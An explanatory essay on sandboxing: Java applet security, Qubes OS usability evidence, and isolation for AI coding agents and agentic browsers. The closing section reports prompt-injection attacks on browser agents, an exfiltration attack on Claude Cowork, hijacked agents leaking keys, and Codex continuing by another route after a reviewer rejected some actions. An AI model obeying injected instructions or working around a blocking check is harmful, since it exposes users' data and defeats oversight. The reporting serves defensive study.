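Java 1.1 let a developer sign an applet with a private key. If the user trusted the signer, the applet got the same access as an installed program. Securing Java's *An Introduction to Java 2 Security* calls this a "black-and-white trust model", much like that of ActiveX, Microsoft's rival technology for running programs in web pages. A word processor applet could now save a letter, but only if it could also read and delete any other file that the user could.

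Java 1.2 (also known as Java 2), released in 1998, replaced full trust with detailed permissions, such as permission to read the files in one directory. *Going Beyond the Sandbox* (Gong, Mueller and colleagues, 1997) promised an "easily configurable security policy". Netscape and Microsoft built similar systems into version 4.0 of their browsers.

Detailed permissions raised a new problem, because programs constantly call Java's own libraries, which have more permissions than they do. Java handled this with stack inspection. The call stack is the computer's list of which piece of code has called which, with the newest call at the top. Mullan and Buckley, in *JEP 486*, give the example of a program that is not allowed to read files but asks Java for the local time. Java keeps its time-zone data in a file, so the request goes like this:

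1. The program calls the time library.
2. The time library has permission to read files. It marks its own entry on the stack as privileged and calls the file library.
3. The file library asks the Security Manager whether it may open the file.
4. The Security Manager goes through the stack from the newest call to the oldest. The file library has permission, so the search continues.
5. The time library has permission too, and its entry is marked. The Security Manager stops there and allows the read, without reaching the program.

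If the program calls the file library directly, the Security Manager reaches the program's entry before finding a marked one, so it denies the request. The search order also stops an untrusted program from gaining privileges by getting privileged code to call it. The untrusted program's entry is then newer than the privileged code's, so the Security Manager reaches it first and denies the request.

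### Who had to write the policy

Stack inspection enforces a policy that someone still has to set. HotJava let users edit lists of the files that applets were allowed to open. Wallach and colleagues suggested grouping permissions under names such as "typical game privileges", so that users would be asked one question instead of many. They also suggested letting company administrators decide for their staff.

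For installed programs, developers had to work out which permissions to grant. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), one of the enhancement proposals through which Java's developers plan changes, describes how hard this was. A developer who wants to stop a program from reading files outside one directory cannot just grant permission to read that directory, because the Security Manager will then block everything else the program needs, such as writing a file. There is no way to grant "everything except reading files", so the developer has to identify every sensitive operation in the program and the libraries it uses.

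Stack inspection made this even harder. Because it checks the whole chain of calls, a program often needed all the permissions of its libraries as well as its own, unless the libraries included extra code to prevent this. Many developers simply granted every permission. Mullan and Buckley report that most of the few applications that turned on the Security Manager did so, which meant they took on the extra work without getting any protection.

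### Flaws and exploits, 1996 to 2013

The sandbox had holes from the beginning. To enforce the rule about network connections, Java looked up the internet addresses of the applet's server and of the machine it was trying to reach, and allowed the connection if any address appeared in both lists. But the owner of a domain name decides which addresses a lookup of that name returns. An attacker could set up a name that returned the addresses of both the attacker's server and a machine inside the victim's company. The lists then overlapped, so the applet could connect to the company's machine. Dean and colleagues built an applet that did this and used an old flaw in mail software to run commands there.

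Sun and Netscape fixed that hole, but Dean and colleagues expected more because of the system's design. If a programmer forgot to make an operation in Java's libraries consult the Security Manager, every applet could use that operation. As Java grew, there were more places to make mistakes. By the time of *JEP 486*, more than 1,000 methods (named pieces of library code) had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges, as the time library does.

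Attackers heavily exploited flaws in the applet sandbox in 2012 and 2013. In January 2013, the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to turn Java off in their browsers. Mozilla made Firefox require a click before running an applet, and Apple blocked the Java plug-in (the add-on that ran applets in the browser) on Macs until Oracle released a fix. The required click stopped hidden applets from running unnoticed, but it also gave everyone who relied on applets at work another prompt to dismiss.

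*Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox* (Coker, Maass and colleagues, 2015) compared how harmless open-source applications and exploits used the Security Manager. The researchers found that developers regularly misunderstood or misused it and that harmless programs did not need all of its flexibility. They then tested two rules, one limiting changes to the Security Manager and the other limiting how code could gain privileges. The rules stopped a representative set of Java 7 exploits without breaking the harmless programs. Java's designers had added the flexibility so that useful programs could leave the sandbox, but much of it seems to have helped only attackers. Because the study looked at open-source applications, it may have missed private business applets that needed more of that flexibility.

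### Removal from browsers and from Java

Browser makers effectively ended applets by dropping support for plug-ins. By late 2015, many had removed it or announced when they would, according to Oracle's *Java Client Roadmap Update* (2018). By 2020, Internet Explorer 11 was the only major browser that still allowed plug-ins. Java's developers then removed the remaining applet support in stages. OpenJDK's *JEP 504* (2024) lists these stages.

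| Year | Java version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 | Developers advised to stop using the applet interface |
| 2018 | 11 | Applet testing tool removed; Oracle's browser plug-in also goes |
| 2021 | 17 | Applet interface and Security Manager marked for removal |
| 2025 | 24 | Security Manager permanently disabled |
| 2026 | 26 | Applet interface removed |

Updates to Java 8 still support applets for the few organisations that depend on them.

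With applets gone, the Security Manager lost its main purpose. *JEP 411* gives further reasons for removing it: few applications used it, its permissions were brittle, libraries were difficult to write for it, and its checks were often unacceptably slow. Java had always left it off for programs started from the command line, to keep them fast. It also did not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list. Most attacks now use malicious data, such as a booby-trapped document, instead of a malicious program.

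Some developers objected. *Discuss JEP 411*, a campaign page, argues that the Security Manager was the way to apply least privilege inside a Java program and that nothing would replace it. Firmstone's *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security* also appeals to least privilege. Java's developers recommend restricting the whole program from outside, with containers (isolated environments that the operating system enforces) or tools such as the Mac's App Sandbox. These are easier to use, but they cannot give one library inside a program fewer permissions than another.

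The evidence that few people used the Security Manager is partly indirect. Mullan and Buckley point to how little discussion there was after Java 17 began warning anyone who turned it on. Organisations that relied on it may have stayed on older versions and never seen the warning. However, the maintainers of several projects, including the widely used web server Tomcat, dropped support for it in the same period, which they would have been less likely to do if many of their users had needed it.

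### Weighing the causes

Oracle attributes the end of plug-ins mainly to phones. Phone browsers typically did not support them, and browser makers wanted the same features on phones and desktops. Browser makers also dropped Flash and Silverlight during the same years, which supports this account. If Java's flaws had been the only problem, they could have blocked Java alone, as Apple did in January 2013. But Flash also had a long history of security holes, so the removal of all plug-ins fits a security explanation too. Oracle had reason to prefer the phone explanation, and it does not mention the exploits in its roadmap.

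Applets may have been losing ground well before then. *The Feature That Made Java Famous Was Already Dead*, a developer's blog post, attributes their decline to slow Java virtual machines, dial-up connections and incompatible versions. It adds that from 2005 ordinary web pages could do much of what applets had done. The post offers no measurements, but the explanation is plausible because visitors with slow connections had to wait for the applet to download and for Java to start, which plain pages did not require.

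The sandbox's restrictions clearly frustrated developers in 1997, and Sun redesigned Java's security partly in response, but nobody seems to have counted how many developers gave up on applets because of them. After Java 1.1, developers could sign an applet to escape the restrictions, so the restrictions are a poor explanation for the decline of applets, which continued for years afterwards. Security flaws alone do not explain the decline either. Dean and colleagues published the flaws they had found in May 1996, and tens of thousands of pages were running Java that October.

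Java's developers disabled the Security Manager years after most browsers had dropped applets, so that decision cannot have caused their decline. Documents record the reasons decision-makers gave, but they cannot show what would have happened to a secure applet sandbox if phones had never become popular. The exploits, the spread of phones and the improvement of ordinary web pages overlapped too closely for anyone to separate their effects. Most likely, better alternatives had already made applets unnecessary, and the exploits gave browser makers a strong reason to drop them sooner.

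### JavaScript in the same browsers

JavaScript, the language built into browsers, faced similar restrictions and prospered. Wallach and colleagues list it with Java and ActiveX among the technologies that generally applied one restrictive policy to every program. A script could not freely read the visitor's files, and the same-origin policy limited the information it could get from other sites. Browsers also had many bugs that let hostile scripts bypass these rules. So neither strict confinement nor a flawed sandbox was enough to make a web technology fail.

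Java applets and JavaScript differed in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. JavaScript needed no plug-in and worked on phones. When someone found a security hole in it, the browser maker could fix it in the next browser update, while Java users had to update a separate program from another company. Browser makers also had far more reason to spend years repairing JavaScript's confinement, as Google did with site isolation, because by then most of the web depended on JavaScript.

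Developers also found ways for web pages to do useful work without leaving the sandbox. A word processor written in JavaScript can keep letters on its own server. The applet sandbox allowed this too, and faster connections made it practical. The word processor can also open a letter from the user's disk through the browser's own file window, much as Dean and colleagues had proposed for applets, and save one by offering it as a download.

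## User counts, interviews and usability audits of Qubes OS

A browser keeps web programs away from a person's files, but most programs installed on an ordinary desktop can read nearly all of them. Qubes OS, a free desktop operating system, prevents this by running different parts of a person's computing in separate virtual machines. The Polish computer scientist Joanna Rutkowska founded the project, and its first full release came out in 2012. Qubes isolates programs more strictly than a phone does, but its users have to decide how to divide their programs and files among the virtual machines. The evidence about those users comes from server logs, surveys of volunteers, a few interviews and reviews of the interface, and it includes little about people who tried Qubes and gave up.

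### How Qubes divides a computer

Qubes runs on Xen, a hypervisor: a program that runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. The project calls each virtual machine a qube. The windows from all the qubes appear on one desktop, and a trusted part of the system draws a coloured border around each window. If the user has given the banking qube a green border and the browsing qube a red one, a fake bank page in the browsing qube still has a red border.

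| Kind of qube | What it contains | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| App qube | The files for one activity, such as work or banking | Limits a break-in to that activity |
| Template | Installed programs that many app qubes share | Lets the user update a program once for all of them |
| Disposable | A temporary system that disappears after use | Opens risky files and pages |
| Vault | Passwords or private keys, with no network connection | Keeps secrets away from programs that go online |
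| Network and USB qubes | The software that controls those devices | Keeps a hostile network or USB stick away from the user's files |

The developers of Qubes assume that attackers will sometimes take over a program, for example with a malicious PDF that exploits a bug in the PDF reader. They try to limit the damage to one qube.

To go further, the attacker needs a flaw in the layer that separates the qubes. Of the 109 security bulletins the project published from 2011 to 2025, 87 concerned Xen, processors or other components outside its control.

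### Opening an attachment and copying one line

To quote a line from an emailed report in a work document, someone using an ordinary desktop double-clicks the attachment, selects the line, presses Ctrl+C, clicks in the document and presses Ctrl+V. This takes five actions and one decision about whether the attachment is safe to open.

On Qubes, the task goes like this for someone who has already set their mail program to open attachments in disposable qubes:

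1. The user double-clicks the attachment and waits for a disposable qube to start and open the file.
2. They select the line and press Ctrl+C, which copies it to the disposable qube's own clipboard.
3. They press Ctrl+Shift+C to move it to a clipboard that belongs to the whole system.
4. They click in the work document and press Ctrl+Shift+V to move the line to the work qube's clipboard.
5. They press Ctrl+V to paste it.

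Qubes therefore adds two key combinations and a wait. Deciding whether to open the attachment matters much less, but the user now has to decide whether text from a stranger's file may enter the work qube. *How to organize your qubes*, the project's guide for beginners, describes a fictional investigative journalist, Bob, whose colleague tells him never to copy text or files from a less trusted qube to a more trusted one. Under that rule, Bob cannot do the fourth step. He would have to read the report in one window and retype the line in another, which takes about 22 seconds for 15 words at 40 words a minute.

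The rule against pasting exists because copied text can include hidden characters, and text pasted into a command window can run as a command. But a line of plain text is far less dangerous than the file it came from, and someone who quotes from reports all day would be strongly tempted to paste.

Marczykowska-Górecka used the same copy-and-paste sequence as a case study in *Bad UX is Bad Security*, a talk at the 2024 FOSDEM conference for open-source developers. She conceded in her slides that people get used to the extra step until it is nearly as automatic as ordinary pasting. Habit makes the step less of a burden, but the step then no longer makes people stop and think. The step still prevents a program in one qube from secretly reading a password that the user copied in another. Qubes also needs a policy to control which qubes may exchange text at all.

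### Deciding what to separate

Setting up the qubes takes more thought than using the clipboard. In *Partitioning my digital life into security domains*, Rutkowska (2011) described starting with work, personal and untrusted qubes and then adding more. The work qube could connect only to a mail server, so tasks such as editing the project's wiki needed a second work qube with web access. Another qube held private messages to a partner. Rutkowska called the scheme quite sophisticated and expected most users to want something simpler.

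Users describe the same difficulty in interviews. *Paper on Qubes*, a post on the project's forum, reprints part of "Bodies not templates", a study whose researchers observed meetings of technologists and activists in Europe between 2016 and 2019. One man spent a long time planning how to divide his data, then installed Qubes and "had trouble actually using it". At a workshop, people drew charts of their separate identities. Some enjoyed inventing new compartments, while others struggled to find any parts of their digital lives that did not overlap.

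Another interviewee, an activist in a country where the authorities beat protesters, found the separation in Qubes natural because she had kept her personal and professional identities apart for years. Her friends already used nicknames in person. The reprinted passages quote only three users, so they show that experiences can differ but not how common each one is.

The beginners' guide also describes users who combine activities in one qube when separating them is inconvenient. Alice, a fictional freelance programmer, usually builds and tests each client's software in its own qube. When she has so many qubes that they use up memory and become a nuisance to manage, she puts several projects in one. Carol, an investor, gives each bank its own qube but uses a single qube for all her credit card accounts, because she has many cards and a thief could do little with online access to them. The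 project based these characters on questionnaires and interviews with users and developers, as well as its own experience.

Merging qubes can weaken protection faster than it saves work. Suppose Alice has five clients, and each client's project has a 1% chance of introducing malware during a year. With separate qubes, an average of 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 clients are exposed a year. In a shared qube, any one project can expose all five clients, which raises the average to 5 × (1 − 0.99⁵), or about 0.25. Merging saves Alice four qubes but makes the expected damage about five times as large. It may still be the right choice if the damage would be minor, as Carol judged with her credit cards.

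The guide allows such compromises. It says that users who want two qubes to share storage should probably combine them, and it warns that too much separation can cause users to lose work, for example when someone forgets to move a finished document out of a disposable qube before closing it. But following this advice requires users to estimate risks that they often cannot see. The guide warns that a skilled attacker may find a connection between two activities that the user thought harmless.

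### How the project counts its users

Qubes OS counts the IP addresses that contact its update servers instead of tracking users individually. The project explained in *qubes counter* (2016) that it considered invasive tracking a threat to users' security. It also rejected opt-in counting because it expected most users to leave the option off.

Qubes OS's *Statistics* page explains the current method. The project counts the distinct addresses each month and makes a separate estimate for people who download updates through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses:

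Tor users = Tor requests × (ordinary addresses ÷ ordinary requests).

For example, if 20,000 ordinary addresses made 400,000 requests and another 100,000 came through Tor, the formula would give 100,000 × (20,000 ÷ 400,000) = 5,000 Tor users, for a total of 25,000. The formula assumes that Tor users make as many requests each as everyone else.

The count can be too high or too low. A laptop that updates at home, at work and in a café may count as three users, while ten colleagues who share an office connection may count as one. The count also omits people whose computers are set to download directly from a mirror, a server that holds a copy of the updates. The method tracks growth better than it measures the exact number of users, provided these habits stay roughly the same.

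A participant in *Whonix user base size*, a forum thread about a related privacy system, wrote that Qubes was "pushing 25K" users. The thread also includes figures from March 2019, so the number is probably several years old. Even if Qubes had ten times as many users today, about 250,000, that would be a tiny fraction of WhatsApp's user base.

### What the user surveys can show

The project has published two large surveys. Qubes OS's *qubes survey results* (2020) covers more than 2,100 people, 54% of whom had Qubes installed. *Results of Qubes OS User Survey 2026* (Marczykowska-Górecka, 2026) covers 1,855 people who answered in June and July. Of these, 1,322 were current users, 284 were former users and 249 had never used Qubes.

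More than 60% of the current Qubes users surveyed in 2026 described themselves as IT professionals, and 30% contributed to open-source software. Activists made up 20%, and journalists 5% (about 66 people). Hardly any of these users wanted somebody else to configure the system for them. People with that preference would probably not have kept using Qubes, so the result does not show what the wider public would want.

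Even among enthusiasts, setup was a common complaint. Marczykowska-Górecka summarises the 2026 answers by calling Qubes "amazing" but potentially "extremely annoying to configure". Users also wanted better graphics performance, easier ways to set up a VPN (a private connection to another network) and clearer instructions. In 2020, about 21% of respondents said Qubes was the operating system they found most comfortable. They could make up at most 39% of the respondents who had Qubes installed.

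Hardware is an obstacle too. OpenNET's *Обновление ОС Qubes 4.3.2, использующей виртуализацию для изоляции приложений* (2026), a Russian report on the October release, lists a minimum of 6 GB of memory and recommends 16 GB. The processor must have features for running virtual machines efficiently and for controlling which memory each device can reach. Without that control, a network card could read the memory of qubes it should not have access to. Intel graphics are preferable because the project has tested other makes less thoroughly. Many respondents to the 2020 survey cited compatibility as a reason for not using Qubes or for giving it up, and in 2026 respondents added that suitable computers were getting more expensive.

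The installation file is 8 GB and takes almost two hours to download at 10 megabits a second. Only 60% of the people who had never used Qubes had a reliable internet connection, compared with more than 80% of current and former users. Marczykowska-Górecka suggests that large downloads may put some people off.

Neither survey can show what share of people give up on Qubes. Former users were 18% of the 2026 respondents who had ever used Qubes, but current users of a system are more likely to hear about its survey and answer it. If current users were ten times as likely to respond, the 284 former users would represent 2,840 people, and about 68% of everyone who had used Qubes would have stopped. Someone whose laptop failed to start the installer might not count themselves as a former user.

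The 2026 survey found no clear connection between people's reasons for leaving and the version they had started with. This could mean newer versions still have the problems that drove earlier users away. But the 284 former users were spread over seven groups of releases, so the survey could probably have detected only a large difference.

### Redesigning the interface

Qubes OS's *Usability & UX* guide tells developers that people often do not use complicated software, and that they should be able to start using an interface without extensive configuration. It recommends safe defaults, ordinary words and fewer repeated steps. The complaints in the 2026 survey suggest that Qubes does not yet meet this standard.

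Ura Design's *Qubes OS Usability Audit* examined the system with journalists in mind, since they need strong security but may lack technical skills. The designers found that technical users often typed commands instead of using the graphical interface. They also found that the colours identifying the qubes had too little contrast, which made text hard to read. They proposed new colours and icons, rewrote the text of the main settings and redesigned the settings page.

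These are sensible repairs, and clearer colours matter for security because Qubes uses them to show which qube a window belongs to. But Ura Design reports no tests with journalists or other users, so the audit cannot show how much easier the new design is to use. The new design also leaves most of the planning to the user. Even with well-written settings pages, a journalist must still work out whether two sources' files belong in the same qube.

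In the FOSDEM talk, Marczykowska-Górecka goes a little further and asks developers to plan for mistakes and shortcuts. She argues that a shortcut people keep using points to a need the system has not met, and that the secure way of doing something should be easier than the insecure way. In Qubes today, putting everything in one qube is the easiest way to avoid the extra clipboard steps.

### Virtual machines or visible work

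The hardware requirements of virtual machines and the work of managing them both deter people from using Qubes, and no study has separated the two effects. The hardware requirements probably matter most before installation, because they can prevent it altogether. Planning qubes and moving data between them matter more afterwards. A faster computer would not have helped the interviewee who installed Qubes but could not work out how to put his data in it.

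Phones avoid most of this work because their sandboxes follow the divisions developers have already made between apps. Qubes is meant to separate activities, which may all use the same browser or word processor. A vendor cannot know in advance which of a person's documents belong to which client, so it cannot write the whole policy for everyone. Replacing the virtual machines with a lighter form of isolation would save memory but would not solve this problem.

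Other companies tried to offer virtual machines without requiring users to design their own compartments. Citrix's XenClient, for example, let administrators manage the virtual machines on employees' laptops from a central server. Citrix ended the product in December 2016, but this is weak evidence against virtual machines, since a business product can fail for many reasons.

### Hiding the virtual machine

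Products that hide the virtual machine are a better test, because users can open a file in the normal way and let the software isolate it. Software from Bromium, a security company, created a small virtual machine for each risky web page or document and deleted the virtual machine afterwards. HP began offering the technology on business computers as Sure Click in 2017, bought Bromium in 2019 and made Sure Click part of its Wolf Security products.

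Microsoft introduced a similar feature for its Edge browser in 2017, later named Microsoft Defender Application Guard. A company's administrators listed the websites they trusted, and Edge opened the others in an isolated virtual machine. Microsoft later extended the feature to Office documents. In late 2023 it announced that it was retiring Application Guard for both Edge and Office, and it left the feature out of the 2024 version of Windows 11.

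| System | Who decides what to isolate | What the user notices | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubes OS | Mostly the user | Separate qubes and extra steps to move data | Still in development, with a small following |
| HP Sure Click | HP's software and company administrators | Usually little, apart from some delays and restrictions | HP kept it for business computers |
| Microsoft Defender Application Guard | Company administrators | A separate browser window with limited functions | Microsoft retired it |

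These products could spare users from planning because their boundary was simpler. Software can often detect that a document came from the internet, but not which client it belongs to. Even this simpler boundary interfered with ordinary work. Unless administrators changed the settings, Edge discarded the isolated session's data afterwards, and people could not copy and paste between Application Guard and the rest of the computer, so quoting a line from an untrusted page would have been easier in Qubes.

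Application Guard also added less protection once browsers had good sandboxes. Site isolation already separated websites without a second operating system. This may have contributed to Microsoft's decision to retire Application Guard, though the retirement alone does not prove it. Application Guard hid its virtual machine from users and still did not last, which suggests that the visible work of using virtual machines is not the only obstacle such systems face.

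*Rescuing the End-user systems from Vulnerable Applications using Virtualization Techniques* (2022) describes qOS, an extension to Linux meant to make the boundary even less noticeable. When the user starts an email program, it runs in a hidden virtual machine, but its window looks normal. If the user downloads a text file and opens it, the text editor runs in the hidden machine too. The researchers tried qOS with programs including a browser, a PDF viewer and the Thunderbird email client, and reported display performance more than 15 times better than with systems based on remote desktop software.

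This would remove nearly all the extra steps from the attachment example, but the protection is coarser because the email program and the attachment share a quarantine. A malicious attachment may be able to reach the user's mail even if it cannot reach the rest of the computer. Qubes can put the attachment in a separate disposable qube, but the user then has to take the extra clipboard steps. The performance tests do not measure whether people would keep using qOS for months on their own computers.

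### The case for serving people at high risk

Defenders of Qubes can reply that market share is the wrong measure, because the system is for people whom skilled attackers have reason to target. Herley's inequality supports this reply. Suppose Qubes takes ten minutes of a user's time a day, or about 61 hours a year. If it lowers the yearly chance of a serious break-in by one percentage point, it is worth the time only if a break-in would be worse than losing 6,000 hours. If it lowers the chance by 20 points, the threshold is about 300 hours. For an activist who risks arrest, a break-in may easily be worse than losing 300 hours, while for most people it would probably be less bad than losing 6,000.

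The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a nonprofit that supports journalists, appears to agree. Qubes OS (2026) lists it as a long-standing partner and the main sponsor of that year's Qubes conference. The foundation leads development of SecureDrop, which whistleblowers use to send documents to news organisations.

The Qubes OS usability guide says the project wants as many people as possible to benefit. A reply in *Paper on Qubes* points out that an ordinary enthusiast can improve a setup over time at little risk, whereas an activist or whistleblower may face serious danger from the first day. The reply also suggests a setup wizard that would ask a few questions and create a sensible arrangement of qubes.

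The foundation's SecureDrop Workstation does something similar for one job. It runs on Qubes and comes with the qubes a newsroom needs, including disposable ones without a network connection for opening documents from strangers. The developers could plan these boundaries because they knew what the journalists would be doing.

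## Surveys and security tests of isolation for AI agents

The developers of SecureDrop Workstation could plan its compartments in advance because they knew what journalists would do with it. People use AI agents for all kinds of work, so it is harder to decide what an agent should be able to access. Most of the useful evidence concerns coding agents on a developer's own computer and agents built into web browsers. The evidence on coding agents consists of a small survey and a good deal of data from the companies that make them, and the evidence on browser agents is mainly security tests.

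### What isolation means for a coding agent

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that replaces most of these questions with two fixed boundaries. The agent can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. Both boundaries are necessary because a hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out the programmer's private keys, and one that could change any file could escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

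Suppose a programmer asks a sandboxed agent to fix a bug:

1. The agent reads the code and edits a file in the project folder, which the sandbox allows.
2. It runs the project's tests, which also stay within the folder.
3. One test needs a missing library, so the agent tries to download it from a server that is not on the approved list.
4. The sandbox blocks the connection, and the programmer gets a prompt asking whether to allow that server.

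Without the sandbox, the programmer would also have had to approve the edit and the test run.

Several products now work this way by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex usually limits the agent to the project folder and leaves the network off. Cursor, which makes a code editor, chose a sandbox over very detailed lists of permitted commands, according to its *Agent Sandboxing*. Zed, another code editor, lets its agent request extra access and shows the user a reason. Phone users refused fewer permission requests when an app gave a reason, so a hijacked agent might also get more access by giving a plausible one.

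A virtual machine is a stricter option. Anthropic used one for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, because it could not expect office workers to judge whether a command was safe. The user chooses a folder, and the agent cannot access the computer's other files. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program outside, so that only the code the agent executes runs in the virtual machine. Corporate customers' security software also could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators can collect logs afterwards but cannot follow that activity live.

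### Who runs coding agents in a sandbox

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those users, 26 (38.2%) ran their agents in a sandbox, seven (10.3%) had stopped using one, and 35 (51.5%) had never used one.

Prasakis recruited the 68 respondents informally, through professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich, and online groups at Georgia Tech. A third of them worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects the share of all coding-agent users who use a sandbox to be well below the survey's 38.2%. Even a random sample of this size would have a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 50%.

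It is also unclear what respondents counted as a sandbox. Seven of the 35 who said they had never used one said that their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. If those seven were relying on it, 48.5% of the sample used a sandbox.

The 33 current and former users could each name more than one difficulty. Eight had trouble with networking, eight had to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Only four complained about speed. Qubes users made similar complaints about setup and moving data. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties, and six of the seven former users said the security benefit was not worth the effort.

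The people who had never used a sandbox gave different reasons:

| Reason (respondents could choose several) | Number of 35 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered it | 21 | 60.0% |
| Did not know of any good options | 11 | 31.4% |
| Benefit did not seem worth the effort | 9 | 25.7% |
| Agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient | 7 | 20.0% |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 | 11.4% |

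An easier tool might persuade the four who found sandboxes too difficult, but it would do little for someone who has never thought of using one. Turning the sandbox on by default would reach both groups. The survey is too small to measure how common each reason is, and its ready-made answers may have influenced responses, but the gap between 21 and four is large enough to suggest that difficulty was not the main obstacle for these respondents.

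### The defaults that SideKernel loosened

Prasakis used the survey to design SideKernel, a sandbox that runs Claude Code on a Mac in a "microVM", a small virtual machine with a stripped-down Linux. Security engineers usually block everything by default and then allow what a program needs. SideKernel relaxes this rule in two places where users had reported trouble.

First, SideKernel automatically shares the folder in which the user starts it. The agent can read, change or destroy anything in that folder. Prasakis accepts this risk because Claude Code can already do the same without a sandbox, so the behaviour matches what users expect. Starting SideKernel in a project folder exposes one project, while starting it in the home folder exposes most of the user's files.

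Second, when the agent starts a service inside the sandbox, such as a test version of a website, SideKernel automatically makes it available to the Mac. Three of the rival tools make users specify such connections before the sandbox starts, when they may not yet know which ones they will need. However, a malicious agent could use the automatic connections to offer a harmful service to programs on the Mac.

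Copying and pasting also works between the Mac and Claude Code in the sandbox. Prasakis lists no risk for this, although Qubes makes users press extra keys to paste between qubes because pasted text can be dangerous. By default, the user still has to approve any file from outside the shared folder, and Claude's login details stay outside the sandbox after the first sign-in.

A single command cuts SideKernel off from the internet, except for the Anthropic service that runs the model. Even one such exception can let an attacker steal files. Claude Cowork also had to allow connections to Anthropic, and outside researchers got it to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this by checking whose account each request used. SideKernel has had no formal security review, so it is unclear whether it has a similar weakness.

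Prasakis then checked five sandboxes for 23 features related to the difficulties in the survey. SideKernel, which Prasakis built, and Docker Sandboxes, a free product from the software company Docker, each had 19, and the other three had 12 each. Prasakis counted a feature if it existed, however awkward it was to use. The scores therefore show how many features each sandbox has for removing these difficulties, but finding out whether the features work would require watching other people use them.

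### What companies report about approval prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI have far more data on permission prompts than any survey, but they choose what to publish, and both sell the products being studied. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, users approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

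A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most prompts concern harmless commands. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. Users do reject some requests, including 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the habituation that researchers found among phone users. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Even so, a prompt offers little protection if most people approve it when the danger is plain.

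A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal users had allowed every command that began with "python". Such a rule lets the agent do almost anything by writing a Python program.

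A sandbox removes most permission prompts. Anthropic's *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of the original announcement, reports 84% fewer prompts in internal use. In OpenAI's illustrative sample of 10,000 internal Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have needed a person's approval. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic measured the reduction in prompts and OpenAI counted the actions that stayed inside the sandbox. Engineers at AI companies may also have better-configured sandboxes than other users.

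The remaining prompts are harder to remove because they concern access that the sandbox's designers could not approve in advance. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Networking was also one of the two most common difficulties in Prasakis's survey.

Both companies now offer a second AI model that answers these requests instead of the user. In OpenAI's sample, the reviewing model approved 713 of the 720 actions. Codex found another way to continue after four of the seven rejections and stopped for the user's input after the other three, so interruptions fell from 720 to three. In August 2026, Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans.

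Automatic review saves users work but doesn't limit what the agent can reach, so its mistakes can do more harm than they would inside a tight sandbox. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

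### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

In an agentic browser, a built-in AI agent can answer questions about web pages and sometimes click and type on the user's behalf. Isolation here means preventing one website from using the agent to reach another. The same-origin policy stops a page from reading another site's data, but an agent that can read both sites may pass data from one to the other.

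In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products in January and February 2026. They built harmless test pages on two domains and asked each agent to summarise the pages, answer questions about them and fill in text boxes. Some of the pages contained frames from the other domain.

| Product | Reads frames from another site | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when asked |
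|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | Only by switching to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
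| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

Every agent that could type into pages could also read frames from other sites, so much of the safer products' safety came from leaving out functions. For example, when the user presses a "Summarize page" button, Firefox sends its agent the text of the main page and nothing else from the page. The agent cannot fill in forms, whether for an attacker or for the user.

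Two agents, Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode, could read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code in web pages, including in frames from other sites.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a complete attack on Atlas in Agent Mode, in which one site obtained another site's data through the agent. The attack worked from both the main page and an embedded frame. The embedded frame is more worrying because it could be an advertisement on a page with private information. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the access this attack needs, but their models refused the simple injected instructions. The researchers did not try more sophisticated ones.

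These tests could not always show whether an agent was unable to do something or had declined to do it. The difference matters because an attacker may find wording that persuades a model to act, but wording cannot give the model access it does not have. Atlas in ordinary mode sometimes included text from frames in early trials and later stopped, which suggests that its limit may have come from the model. Companies update these products often, so the table describes them as of early 2026.

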